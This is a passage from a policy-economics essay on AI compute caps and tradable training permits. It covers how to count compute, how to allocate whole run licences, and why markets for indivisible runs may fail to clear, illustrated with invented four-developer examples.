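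### Charge for new compute, but apply the ceiling to a model's history

An aggregate cap limits the computation done in a year, so each operation should require permits only once. A ceiling limits the computation that goes into one model, so it has to include operations from earlier years and other companies. Using one figure for both leads to double counting.

In the shared base model example described earlier, the base uses three units and four developers each add 1.75, for a total of 10 units, exactly the cap. Each finished model has a history of 4.75 units, and the four histories add up to 19 because each includes the base. A regulator that required permits for each model's full history would demand nearly twice as many as exist and forbid a plan that stays within the cap. For the ceiling, however, 4.75 is the right figure for each model, and all four comply with a limit of five.

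If two of the developers merged their copies, the resulting model would have a history of 3 + 1.75 + 1.75 = 6.5 units, because their shared base counts only once. Adding the two histories would count the base twice and give 9.5. Both figures exceed the ceiling, so the developers could sell the four copies but not merge them.

A developer also owes permits when it generates synthetic data for training, whether or not it later uses the data. This answers an industry objection to the EU's rule, that companies can't easily trace which generated data end up in the final mix. The compute a model uses to attempt problems during reinforcement learning should count in the same way. A rule that counted only the updates to the model would have missed 80% of the compute used for INTELLECT-2.

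The law also has to name one company to surrender the permits for each job. Otherwise a cloud company and its customer, or two partners in a joint run, might both report the same job, or each might assume the other had. For joint runs, a permit law could copy the EU, where the coordinator of a consortium is typically the provider of its model, according to Freshfields.

### Add up the pieces of a split run

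If the law exempts small runs, developers have a reason to split large ones, as in the earlier example of a 1.1-unit run split into two of 0.55. Adding up all the compute that goes into the same model catches these pieces if the developer later combines them. Larsen and Dean's logs would help, because each research job has a pointer to the jobs and AI agents it started. An auditor could follow the pointers from a finished model back to its parts.

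If the developer never joins the pieces, it has two small models. The ceiling doesn't apply to them, but together they use 1.1 units of compute, which should count toward the cap. The regulator can ensure this by giving a company and its affiliates one shared exemption a year instead of one for each run. With an annual exemption of 0.01 units, a company that used 1.1 units would owe permits for at least 1.09, however it divided the work.

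### A risk multiplier changes the size of the cap

The discount that Christoph proposes for developers with good safeguards would take the form of a multiplier:

permits owed = multiplier × compute used

He gives no values, so the ones here are invented. At a multiplier of 0.8, C's four-unit run takes 3.2 permits of one unit each, and at 1.5 it takes six. With permits at $2bn each, the difference is $5.6bn.

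The multiplier also changes how much training the cap allows. Ten permits cover 12.5 units of compute if everyone has a multiplier of 0.8, and 6.7 units if everyone has a multiplier of 1.5. The table shows the most valuable set of whole runs in each case, with the same ceiling of five units.

| Multiplier for all developers | Permits C needs | Runs that go ahead | Permits used | Actual compute (units) |
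|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | B, C and D | 9.6 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 4 | B and C | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 6 | B | 7.5 | 5 |

At 0.8, three runs fit where two did before, and the year's training exceeds the nominal cap by 20%. A regulator that caps compute as a rough stand-in for risk may accept the excess, because safer developers are using the extra compute. But a regulator can't accept it if the goal is to limit compute itself, for example to slow frontier development or keep a treaty promise.

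The simplest remedy is to keep the multiplier at one or higher. The safest developers would then use permits at the normal rate and everyone else would use them at a higher rate, so total compute could not exceed the cap. The regulator could instead keep the discounts and add a separate limit of 10 units on actual compute, but then a developer with enough permits might still have to wait for room under the second limit.

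Whichever it chooses, the ceiling must apply to actual compute. A's six-unit run at a multiplier of 0.8 requires only 4.8 permits, so a ceiling measured in permits would allow it.

Evaluators also can't test a model before it exists. If C bought 3.2 permits expecting a good score and the finished model received a multiplier of 1.5, C would owe another 2.8. The regulator should therefore set the multiplier before the run, based on the developer's security and past record, and let the finished model's results affect the multiplier for the developer's next run.

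### Round once a year for each company

Pollution regulators can largely ignore rounding. The US Acid Rain Program has limited sulphur dioxide from power stations since 1995, with one allowance for each ton. It adds up the hourly emissions for the year and rounds the total to the nearest ton, with half tons rounded up. The EU Emissions Trading System uses allowances of one tonne of carbon dioxide. Its plants convert other greenhouse gases into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, round the annual total for each gas to a whole tonne, and add the rounded figures. For a plant that emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rounding changes the total by at most half a tonne, or 0.00005%.

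Compute permits could be far larger relative to what they cover. The table shows the largest error if the regulator rounds to the nearest permit, again at a price of $2bn per unit.

| Permit size (FLOP) | Permits in the cap | Largest error (FLOP) | Share of B's five-unit run | Value of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 100,000 | 5 × 10^21 | 0.001% | $100,000 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 5 × 10^23 | 0.1% | $10 million |
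| 10^26 | 10 | 5 × 10^25 | 10% | $1 billion |

If the regulator always rounds up, the largest error is nearly twice as big.

Rounding each run separately gives developers a reason to choose run sizes that round down. With permits of 10^26 FLOP, a run of 0.49 units rounds to zero, so ten such runs use 4.9 units and need no permits. If the runs were added together before rounding, they would need five. Permits of 10^24 FLOP leave the same loophole for runs below 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about the size of Covenant-72B's training run. A developer would need a thousand of those to use 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP without permits, which is not many for experiments, though it would be for finished models.

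Rounding every run up has the opposite effect and puts small runs at a disadvantage. A hundred experiments of 0.01 units each would need a hundred of the largest permits, although together they use only one unit of compute.

Both distortions nearly disappear if the regulator adds up a company's FLOP for the whole year and rounds the total once. The Acid Rain Program moved in this direction in 2006, when it began comparing emissions with allowances for whole power plants instead of for each generating unit.

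Each company's annual total should be rounded up, because rounding to the nearest permit can break the cap. With permits of 10^26 FLOP, three companies that each used 3.49 permits' worth of compute would surrender nine permits in total for almost 10.5 permits' worth. With permits of 10^24 FLOP, rounding up costs a company less than $20 million. Smaller permits would add little accuracy for frontier developers, since even a 1% error in measuring B's run equals five permits of 10^24 FLOP. If the cap also covers universities and small companies, permits of 10^22 FLOP would be fairer, and they cost no more to issue electronically.

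### Hold permits before the run, surrender them afterwards

In pollution markets, plants hand in allowances after the year ends, normally by 1 March in the Acid Rain Program and by 30 September in the EU. A plant without enough allowances pays a penalty and still owes the missing ones, so its excess emissions reduce a later year's supply.

That arrangement is dangerous when a few buyers need very large quantities. Suppose all four developers start their runs in January and plan to buy permits later. By December they have used 18 units but only 10 permits exist, so trading cannot cover the rest. The regulator could order some of them to delete their models, but by then they may have sold access, trained smaller models on the outputs, or learned things that help with the next run.

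A penalty would have to exceed what the run is worth, and existing AI fines are much too small. Under the AI Act, the maximum for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission (2025). For a company with a turnover of $50bn, that is $1.5bn, which is less than the price of one permit in the example, and B would be willing to pay it for a run worth $11bn.

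If developers have to hold permits before they start, nobody can use compute that the cap doesn't cover, but the rule ties up money. Five permits at $2bn cost B $10bn, and buying them six months early costs another $400m at 8% annual interest. Prior checks also need staff and deadlines. The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It has a procedure that a permit system could adapt. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government sends the treaty's agency the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the run may begin, though the agency can extend that deadline. The agency also approves a list of small changes in advance, so developers don't have to apply again for each one.

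The two methods work well together. Before starting a run, a developer blocks enough permits to cover the estimated compute, so it can't sell or use them for anything else. When the run ends, it surrenders permits for the compute it used and gets the rest back.

The regulator could reduce the cost by letting developers block permits a month at a time. The cap would still hold because training would stop when the permits ran out, and the developer could later resume from a checkpoint. B would save interest but risk finding no seller for the last permits it needs.

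### When a run exceeds its estimate by 10%

C estimates that its run will take four units, but it needs 4.4, perhaps because faulty chips forced it to repeat some steps or because it decided to train on more data. If C had to hold permits before training, it will use up its four units before the run is finished. It can pause and look for another 0.4, which would cost $800 million at $2 billion per unit, or it can lower the learning rate early and finish with what it has. According to the corrected scaling law, a model trained with four units has a reducible loss about 1.7% higher than one trained with 4.4, so C would probably not pay an exorbitant price for the extra permits.

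If permits are due only afterwards, C has already used the extra compute and must buy 0.4 permits before the deadline at whatever price the sellers ask. C can no longer stop early, so the most it would pay depends on the penalty.

In the example, the cap has room for this overrun. B and C plan to use nine units between them. If both exceed their estimates by 10%, they will use 9.9, and D's spare unit would cover the extra 0.9. Without the ceiling, A and C would have planned to use all 10 units, and the same overrun would take them to 11.

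B can't use D's spare unit, however, because a 10% overrun would take its run to 5.5 units, above the ceiling of five. It is better to make the ceiling strict and leave the margin to the developer, because if the regulator allowed a tolerance, developers would soon treat the ceiling as 5.5. If B plans a run of 4.5 units, a 10% overrun brings it to 4.95. If the estimate proves accurate, B's reducible loss is about 2% higher than it would be at five units.

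## Allocate permits when the shares are smaller than a run

The 10 units in the example are worth $20bn at $2bn each, so a regulator that gives its permits away hands out a lot of money. If developers can't trade, the allocation rule also determines who trains a model.

### Five ways to divide ten units

Comparing the methods requires a few more invented facts. Last year A, B, C and D used training compute in the ratio 4:3:2:1. A and B are in a country of 350 million people, C in one of 1.4 billion and D in one of 250 million. C uses 20% less energy per FLOP than A and B, and D uses 50% less. The ceiling is still five units.

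| Basis | A | B | C | D | Planned runs possible without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past use | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | None |
| Population | 0.875 | 0.875 | 7 | 1.25 | C |
| Efficiency benchmark | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | None |
| Auction that accepts bids for whole runs | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 | B and C |

Grandfathering, which allocates permits by past use, disrupts existing companies least and is therefore the easiest method to pass. It also rewards the companies whose growth led to the cap. Company A receives permits worth $8bn, even though the ceiling forbids its planned run. Newcomers get nothing unless the regulator keeps a reserve for them. The baseline has to be a year that ended before anyone expected the law, or companies will train more to earn permits.

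Equal shares need no baseline, but the regulator has to decide who qualifies. If a fifth developer registers, each share falls from 2.5 units to two. A company could also register three subsidiaries and collect three more shares. Affiliates therefore have to count as one developer, and applicants should have to show that they can carry out a large run.

Dividing a cap by population makes sense only between countries. The argument for it is that people everywhere bear the risks of AI, whether or not their country has a developer. A country without a developer could sell its permits and spend the income as it liked. But the method gives A and B, which have the two most valuable plans, less than a unit each.

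An auction avoids arguments about baselines and raises money for the public. But it favours richer companies, and B would have to pay for all five units of its run instead of 2.5.

### An efficiency benchmark for inference

Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi give the most detailed allocation formula for AI. Their *AI Cap-and-Trade* scheme covers companies that use more than a set number of FLOP to serve customers. They would give allowances away because they fear companies would move abroad to avoid paying for them. They reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users, such as OpenAI, would have to turn customers away if it got the same allowance as a small firm like Harvey AI.

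Their formula comes from carbon markets:

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company performs for inference, perhaps averaged over two years as in the EU's carbon market. The benchmark is a standard amount of power per FLOP. Carbon regulators set their benchmarks at, for example, 90% of the industry average or the level of the best 10% of producers. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the regulator can raise it for a company that runs on hydropower and lower it for one that burns fossil fuels, broke the rules last year, or abuses a monopoly. Companies can sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

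The allowance is an amount of power, so the number of FLOP it covers depends on the company's efficiency. Suppose two companies each perform 100 FLOP and the benchmark is 90% of the average power per FLOP. A company of average efficiency can perform only 90 FLOP with its allowance, so it has to cut back or buy more allowance. A company that needs half the average power per FLOP can perform 180, so it can still perform 100 and sell 44% of its allowance. Bornstein and Bedi hope that small, efficient companies will earn money this way.

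This formula would not limit training compute. If the whole industry halved its power per FLOP, the benchmark and the number of allowances would also halve, but each allowance would cover twice as many FLOP, so the total would stay the same. Bornstein and Bedi expect the falling benchmark to reduce the number of FLOP, but under their formula that happens only at companies that improve more slowly than the benchmark. Because allowances rise with output, a company that trained more this year would get more next year. In the table above, the shares had to shrink by 13% to fit within 10 units.

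### Does the proof work for training?

*AI Cap-and-Trade* also contains a proof that companies use fewer FLOP under the scheme. Let x be the FLOP a company uses in a year. More FLOP improve its model's performance, but with diminishing returns, so the model's loss is 1/x^k for some positive k. Each FLOP costs a to perform. The company receives allowances for F FLOP and can buy or sell any number at price b. It chooses x to make this as large as possible:

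−1/x^k − a × x + b × (F − x)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best choice without the scheme and with it:

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) without, and x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with

The second is smaller whenever b is positive. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company cuts its use from 1 to 0.5. It sells 0.3 if its allowance is 0.8 and buys 0.3 if its allowance is 0.2. Simulations in the paper show that companies with large enough allowances end up better off than without the scheme. In this example, the company is better off only if its allowance exceeds two-thirds.

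F doesn't appear in the answer, so the reduction comes entirely from the price. The proof assumes a fixed positive price instead of deriving the market price. If the regulator issued more allowances than companies wanted to use, the price would fall to zero and no company would use less.

The proof also assumes that x can be any non-negative number, because otherwise the derivative would not give the best choice. This assumption is harmless for inference. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that a typical query takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP and that OpenAI performs around 10^27 FLOP of inference a year, so adding or removing one query changes the total by less than a trillionth.

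B's training run has only two useful sizes, zero and five units. B will pay up to $11bn for the permits, so it trains whenever they cost less than $2.2bn each. A price rise from $1bn to $2bn doesn't change B's use, but a rise to $2.3bn cuts it to zero. A permit price therefore never increases B's compute use, but it may not reduce it either.

The other result, that a company's allowance doesn't affect how many permits it uses, still holds if B can always buy the permits it lacks at the going price p. With 2.5 free permits, B ends up with $(11 − 2.5p) billion if it trains and $2.5p billion if it sells its permits. It prefers to train when p is below 2.2, as it would with no free permits, so the initial allocation changes how rich B is but not what it does. But if B has 4.5 permits and can't find a seller for the last half permit, whether it can do the run depends on its allocation.

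### Equal quotas for countries

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule that would have limited most countries to equal quotas of AI chips. The rule, archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), measures chips in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. At the 16-bit speed given earlier, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

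Eighteen allies were exempt from the quotas, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes were to get almost no advanced chips. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts at roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could get up to twice as much if its government gave security assurances. Once a country reached its quota, the US would deny further applications.

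The same limit applied to India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and the Solomon Islands, with fewer than a million. The law firm ArentFox Schiff predicted a "compliance nightmare for everyone" in *The Parting Blow*. Within each country, the quota went to whoever got a licence first. The rule gave governments no right to sell what they didn't need, so India could not have bought the Solomon Islands' unused quota.

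Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The White House estimated that this was about 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. At the speed and utilisation assumed earlier, 1,700 H100s perform about 0.2 units of computation a year, so B's five-unit run would take 23 years. The run would take nine and a half months on a whole country's 50,000 chips. If ten companies shared those chips equally, each would need almost eight years to do the same run.

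Large buyers that met strict security conditions could also apply for their own quota in a particular country. This quota started at 633 million TPP and rose to 5.06 billion in 2027, more than six times the country's general quota. Chips bought under it would not count against the country's limit, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. A compute treaty could similarly give everyone a small, equal quota and license frontier runs separately, but the licensed compute would have to count towards the aggregate cap.

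Nobody knows how well the quotas would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would not enforce it (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The department also promised a replacement, which Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* describes as a framework for sharing technology with trusted partners.

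A US rule of January 2026 lets China buy at most half as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as American customers have bought. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, assumes that American customers have bought 1.7 million, and so estimates that China could buy up to 850,000. This kind of quota limits the ratio between the two countries' purchases but not their total.

### How would Plan A divide its cap between the US and China?

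If each country starts from its own production, Plan A's limit of fourfold growth a year in chips and robots amounts to allocation by past use. A country that makes five times as many chips as its rival at the start will still make five times as many after ten years.

The US and China would each prefer one rule for AI chips and another for industrial robots. The US leads in AI chips, so it would gain from allocating permits by past use, while allocating them by population would give China about four times as many as the US. China has about five times as many industrial robots as the US, so allocating by past use would preserve its lead there, and allocating by population would slightly reduce it. Negotiators have no obvious compromise, and they also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

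*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects to the plan's rule for settling disputes, which would ban a training practice if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considered it unsafe. The critique argues that this merely lets the strongest countries use force in a well-informed way, which is not what an agreement between peers should do. The same objection applies to dividing the cap. If bargaining power determines the shares, a country that becomes stronger has a reason to reopen the deal.

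Even a share that both presidents accept might not last. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats the United States as if one person could commit it for a decade. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property claims, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties.

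### Divide whole licences like seats in a parliament

If a treaty issues run licences instead of permits, its members must divide a small number of whole licences. Parliaments face the same problem, called apportionment, when they divide seats among regions. Suppose a treaty issues ten licences, each for one run of up to five units, to three countries whose claims are in the ratio 6:6:2. Their exact entitlements are 4.29, 4.29 and 1.43 licences.

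The largest-remainder method first gives each country the whole part of its entitlement. It then gives the leftover licences, one each, to the countries with the largest fractions. The table shows the results for ten licences and for eleven.

| Licences | Exact entitlements | Whole parts | Left over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.29, 4.29, 1.43 | 4, 4, 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 2 |
| 11 | 4.71, 4.71, 1.57 | 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 5, 5, 1 |

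The third country loses a licence because the cap has risen. All three entitlements grow by 10%, but 10% of 4.29 is more than 10% of 1.43, so the fractional parts of the two large countries' entitlements overtake the small one's. The US Census Office found this problem in 1880, when it calculated that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of Representatives with 299 members but only seven in one with 300.

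Under a divisor method, the treaty's administrator instead divides every claim by the same number and rounds the results, adjusting the number until the rounded results add up to the licences available. If there are eleven licences and the administrator rounds down, a divisor of 1.2 gives 5, 5 and 1.67, which become 5, 5 and 1. To issue more licences, the administrator lowers the divisor, which raises every result before rounding. A higher cap therefore can't reduce anyone's number of licences, provided that ties are always broken in the same order.

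Rounding down favours large countries. If four countries have 75%, 9%, 8% and 8% of the claims, the largest gets nine of ten licences, although it is entitled to 7.5. Rounding to the nearest whole number gives 7, 1, 1 and 1. But if three countries have claims of 6:6:2, rounding to the nearest whole number leaves all three tied for the last places whether there are ten or eleven licences, so the treaty would need a tie-break.

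Michel Balinski and Peyton Young proved that no method is perfect. They considered two reasonable demands:

- Every party gets its exact entitlement rounded either up or down.
- A party whose claim grows relative to another's never loses a seat to it.

The largest-remainder method meets the first demand but can violate the second, whereas divisor methods meet the second but can violate the first, as in the example with nine licences. The Balinski–Young theorem, set out in *Fair Representation* (1982), states that no method can guarantee both when there are four or more parties. A method can still meet the first demand and ensure that no party loses a seat because the total has risen. Balinski and Young designed one in the 1970s.

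For a compute treaty, the second demand is more important. Claims based on population or installed chips change every year, and a country that lost a frontier run to a rival whose claim was shrinking would have good reason to leave the treaty. A divisor method that rounds to the nearest whole number prevents such transfers, and only rarely gives a country more than its entitlement rounded up or less than its entitlement rounded down.

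No formula helps much when every share is smaller than one licence. In the four-developer example, the cap allows two licences. Claims of 4:3:2:1 give A, B, C and D entitlements of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The largest-remainder method and the usual divisor methods give A and B one licence each, every year that the claims stay the same. With equal shares, each developer is entitled to half a licence, and these methods can't determine which two should get one.

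### Draw lots

A lottery can give each developer a chance equal to its fraction. To award exactly two licences, the regulator places the four entitlements end to end on a line of length two. A occupies 0 to 0.8, B 0.8 to 1.4, C 1.4 to 1.8 and D 1.8 to 2. The regulator draws a random number between zero and one, and awards licences to the developers at that point and at the point one further along. A and B win together 40% of the time, A and C 40%, and B and D 20%. A therefore wins 80% of the time, B 60%, C 40% and D 20%. The mathematician Geoffrey Grimmett proposed this method for allocating parliamentary seats in 2004, with the parties placed on the line in random order.

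Lotteries cost little to run and are hard to influence by lobbying, and over many years they give everyone the right share on average. But a developer can't sensibly build a data centre for a run that has a 40% chance of being permitted. A lottery also doesn't favour the more valuable runs. If all four developers have equal chances and can't resell their licences, the expected value of the runs is $11.35bn, compared with $18.2bn if B and C win. The $11.35bn includes nothing for A, because the ceiling forbids its run.

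Resale corrects that but attracts speculators. In the 1980s the US telecommunications regulator gave away mobile-phone licences by lottery and received around 400,000 applications, many from people who did not intend to build a network. One group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to a phone company for $41 million. A compute regulator could keep speculators out by limiting the lottery to developers that already have an entitlement, though the winners would still receive a windfall.

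### Take turns

Rotation gives the same average shares without relying on chance. Each developer has an account, and the regulator adds the developer's entitlement to it every year. The two developers with the highest balances get the licences, and the regulator deducts one licence from each of their accounts.

| Year | A's balance | B's balance | C's balance | D's balance | Licences go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
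| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | A and B |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | A and C |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B and D |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | A and C |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | A and B |

After five years A has received four licences, B three, C two and D one, exactly in line with their claims, and all balances are back to zero. Everyone knows the schedule in advance and can build accordingly.

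The European Central Bank has rotated votes on its Governing Council since 2015. The governors from the five largest euro-area economies share four votes, the other governors share 11, and the votes rotate monthly. A governor without a vote can still attend and speak, and will soon vote again. D, by contrast, has to wait until the third year for its turn, while competitors sell newer models and hire its researchers. It also has to trust that the cap will last that long, because if the government repeals it in year two, D gets nothing from the rotation. Rotation between rival countries has the same weakness, and the country that goes second may not trust the first to keep its promise.

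Letting developers buy and sell their turns is a partial remedy. D could sell its place in year three to C, or buy A's place in year two.

### Share a run

Two developers who each hold half a licence could pool their halves for one run, just as they could pool permits. With equal shares, A could join B and C could join D, and all four would have access to a five-unit model without having to wait or gamble.

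Choosing partners is difficult. Four developers can pair up in three ways, and if everyone wants to partner with B, it can demand more than half the benefit. With five developers, one is left without a partner. Competition authorities may object to rivals planning their most important product together. Countries would also have to agree on who guards the finished model, and either partner could copy it and leave. Pooling therefore works best when it is voluntary, because partners assigned by a regulator would probably withhold their best methods from each other.

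### Certificates for a tenth of a child

The last remedy is to divide each licence into fractions that people can collect. The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed this for population control in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Every girl approaching maturity would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, or whatever number would keep the population constant. The unit would be the "deci-child", which a woman could buy, inherit or receive as a gift, and ten of them would legally entitle her to have one child.

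A woman with 22 certificates can have two children and has two certificates left. If four such women sell their leftovers to a fifth, she has ten left and can have a third child. Boulding expected the market to reduce inequality, because rich people who wanted large families would pay poorer people who didn't. He admitted that the scheme seemed absurd, but thought this was only because it was unfamiliar.

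The main objection is moral. Many people regard having children as a basic right that the state should neither ration nor put up for sale, and a poor woman who sells her certificates may have had little choice. Enforcement is also cruel, since any fine for an unlicensed birth takes money from the child too. Nor is the promised equality certain. David de la Croix and Axel Gosseries modelled tradable procreation rights in 2009 and found that redistribution benefits the poor only if certificates are expensive enough.

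Most of this doesn't carry over to AI. A company has no basic right to train a five-unit model, and a regulator can order it to delete one, although copies may survive. The practical problem is that the compute market has only four developers, so one that is short of permits may struggle to find a seller. Boulding's market would have had millions of women in it, so anyone short of a few certificates could easily have found a seller.

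Suppose the regulator divides the two licences into 20 certificates and gives each developer five. A and D could sell theirs to B and C, which would then have ten each, enough for a licence each. But if D sells three certificates to B and two to C while A refuses to sell, B has eight, C has seven and A has five, so nobody can train. The regulator could prevent this with a lottery at the end of the trading period, in which every certificate gives its holder a 10% chance of a licence. B's chance would be 80%, C's 70% and A's 50%, which add up to two licences. A could then no longer stop every run by refusing to sell. However, B will pay less for its last two certificates if it already has an 80% chance without them.

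Certificates also have the main drawback and the main benefit of run licences. C needs ten certificates for its four-unit run, as many as B needs for five units, but the regulator can still check each run.

### Alaska's fishing quotas come in blocks

Alaska's halibut and sablefish fishery has used indivisible quotas since 1995. Fishermen own shares of the total catch, which determine how many pounds they may land each year. To keep large operators from buying up the small ones, the government issued a fisherman's first allocation as a block if it came to less than 20,000 pounds at the 1994 catch limits. The owner could only sell a block whole. At first nobody could hold more than two blocks of one species in the same area, or more than one if they also held divisible quota.

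Some blocks were too small to be worth a fishing trip. The programme therefore had a "sweep-up" rule, which let fishermen permanently merge small blocks if the result was no larger than 1,000 pounds for halibut or 3,000 for sablefish. These limits soon proved too low, and at the end of 1996 the government raised them to 3,000 and 5,000 pounds.

However, Kasey Kroetz, James Sanchirico and Daniel Lew estimated in 2015 that trading restrictions, including the block rule, reduced the value of Alaska's halibut fishery by 25% and its sablefish fishery by 9%. Alaska accepted that loss to keep small operators in business. A compute regulator would have to decide whether it wants many small developers or only wants to prevent one very large run.

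For the second purpose, it could borrow the sweep-up rule and set the limit at the size of the largest legal run. Each of the four developers would receive a block of 2.5 units and could merge two blocks into one of five units, but no larger. B could then buy A's block and carry out its run. C could buy D's block and use four units, but the fifth would sit idle because C couldn't split the merged block to sell it. Allowing C to return the spare unit to the regulator would solve that.

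Alaska's blocks also shrink when the catch limit falls, and fishermen catch less. If the compute cap fell from 10 units to eight and every block shrank in proportion, B's merged block would cover only four units, and B would again be unable to do its five-unit run. The regulator could instead keep the blocks at 2.5 units and issue three rather than four. Two of the three could be merged for one five-unit run, but the four developers would need a lottery or a rota to decide who went without a block that year.

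## Run a market when buyers need whole runs

*Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (Montgomery, 1972) proved that companies trading pollution permits in a competitive market meet the cap at the lowest total cost, no matter who received the permits at first. Economists still rely on this result when they argue for trade. *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits* (Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg, 1983) stresses that the regulator doesn't have to know each company's cost of cutting emissions. But the usual argument assumes that companies can adjust a little at a time. Developers that need whole training runs can't, and with only four of them, there may be no price at which they buy exactly the ten units in the cap.

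### What a carbon market assumes

Suppose a carbon permit costs $50. A plant that can avoid its next tonne of emissions for $30 does so and sells its permit to a plant that would have to spend $70. Both gain, so permits move to whoever values them most (Tietenberg, 2003). Trade continues until avoiding one more tonne would cost every plant $50, when shifting a tonne of cuts from one plant to another would save nothing.

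This works because each further tonne costs more to avoid than the last, a pattern economists call convex costs. Chavez and Stranlund (2003) assume this in their model of a permit market. Krupnick and colleagues assume it in a footnote, where they add that rising costs are sufficient for their diagram but not strictly necessary. With convex costs, each extra permit is worth less to a company than the one before, so if the price rises slightly, the company buys slightly fewer. But B buys five units or none, so a small change in the price can shift demand by half the cap.

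### No price sells exactly ten units

This example ignores the ceiling of five units per run for now, so that A can carry out its six-unit run. The table shows what the four developers would buy at each price.

| Price per unit | Buyers | Units demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Above $2.2bn | None | 0 |
| $2.0bn to $2.2bn | B | 5 |
| $1.8bn to $2.0bn | A and B | 11 |
| $1.5bn to $1.8bn | A, B and C | 15 |
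| Below $1.5bn | All four | 18 |

At exactly $2bn, A makes no profit whether or not it buys, so demand is either 5 or 11 units, never the 10 available. If the regulator asks slightly more than $2bn, half the cap goes unsold, and if it asks slightly less, A and B together want one unit too many.

The best use of the cap is to let A and C train, for a total value of $19.2bn. No single price produces that result, because C buys only if the price is $1.8bn or less and B stays out only if it is $2.2bn or more.

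Any price that clears the market must produce the most valuable set of runs, because every developer makes its most profitable choice at that price. The value of the runs equals the developers' profits plus what they pay for the permits. Dividing the ten units differently couldn't raise total profits at that price, and the permits would cost the same in total whoever bought them, so no other division could be worth more. *Counteracting Inequality in Markets via Convex Pricing* (2020) proves this without assuming that goods are divisible. A clearing price could therefore support only A and C, but no price supports that pair, so no clearing price exists.

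### The market falls $1.8bn short

Now suppose developers could buy fractions of a run and get the same fraction of its value. The regulator would serve the developers in order of value per unit. B would get its five units, and A would get the other five and carry out five-sixths of its run:

$11bn + 5/6 × $12bn = $21bn

With whole runs, the most value buyers can produce under the cap is $19.2bn, which is $1.8bn less than if runs could be split. Bikhchandani and Mamer (1997), in *Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities*, showed that clearing prices exist exactly when these two totals are equal, so no prices clear this market.

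To see why the gap rules out a clearing price, pick any price p and add up what everyone expects to receive at it:

expected total = 10 × p + the profit of every developer that would buy at p

At $2bn a unit, the sellers expect $20bn for ten units and B expects a profit of $1bn, for a total of $21bn. The total is $21.2bn at $1.8bn a unit and $22bn at $2.2bn. At any price it is at least $21bn, the value of the best fractional plan. If the market cleared, the runs would have to produce this total, because all their value goes either to the sellers or to the developers as profit. But no set of whole runs within the cap is worth more than $19.2bn, so at any price the sellers and developers together expect at least $1.8bn more than the runs can produce.

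Smaller permits would not close the gap. *The Multiple-partners Assignment Game with Heterogeneous Sales and Multi-unit Demands* studies markets where goods also come in whole units, but total value rises in proportion to the number traded. In those markets, some whole-number solution is always as good as the best fractional one. If A valued each of its six units separately at $2bn, and B valued each of its five at $2.2bn, they would buy five each at $2bn and the market would clear.

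### Why more developers would help

The fractional plan cuts only one run, A's. With any number of developers, the regulator would serve them in order of value per unit, so at most one, the last served, would get part of a run. The mismatch can't be much larger than a single run, however large the market grows.

Ross Starr generalized this observation in 1969, in *Quasi-equilibria in markets with non-convex preferences*, using a theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman about adding together sets with gaps in them. In a large market, the possible mismatch depends on the number of kinds of goods, not the number of traders, so the mismatch per trader shrinks towards zero as the market grows, as Starr writes in his encyclopedia entry *Shapley–Folkman theorem*.

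The next table shows markets with 10 and 100 copies of each of the four developers, with the cap raised in proportion. At $2bn per unit, every copy of B buys, and copies of A buy until another whole run no longer fits under the cap.

| Developers | Cap (units) | Unsold at $2bn per unit | Gap between fractional runs and the best whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 (50%) | 8.6% |
| 40 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 0.8% |
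| 400 | 1,000 | 2 (0.2%) | 0.08% |

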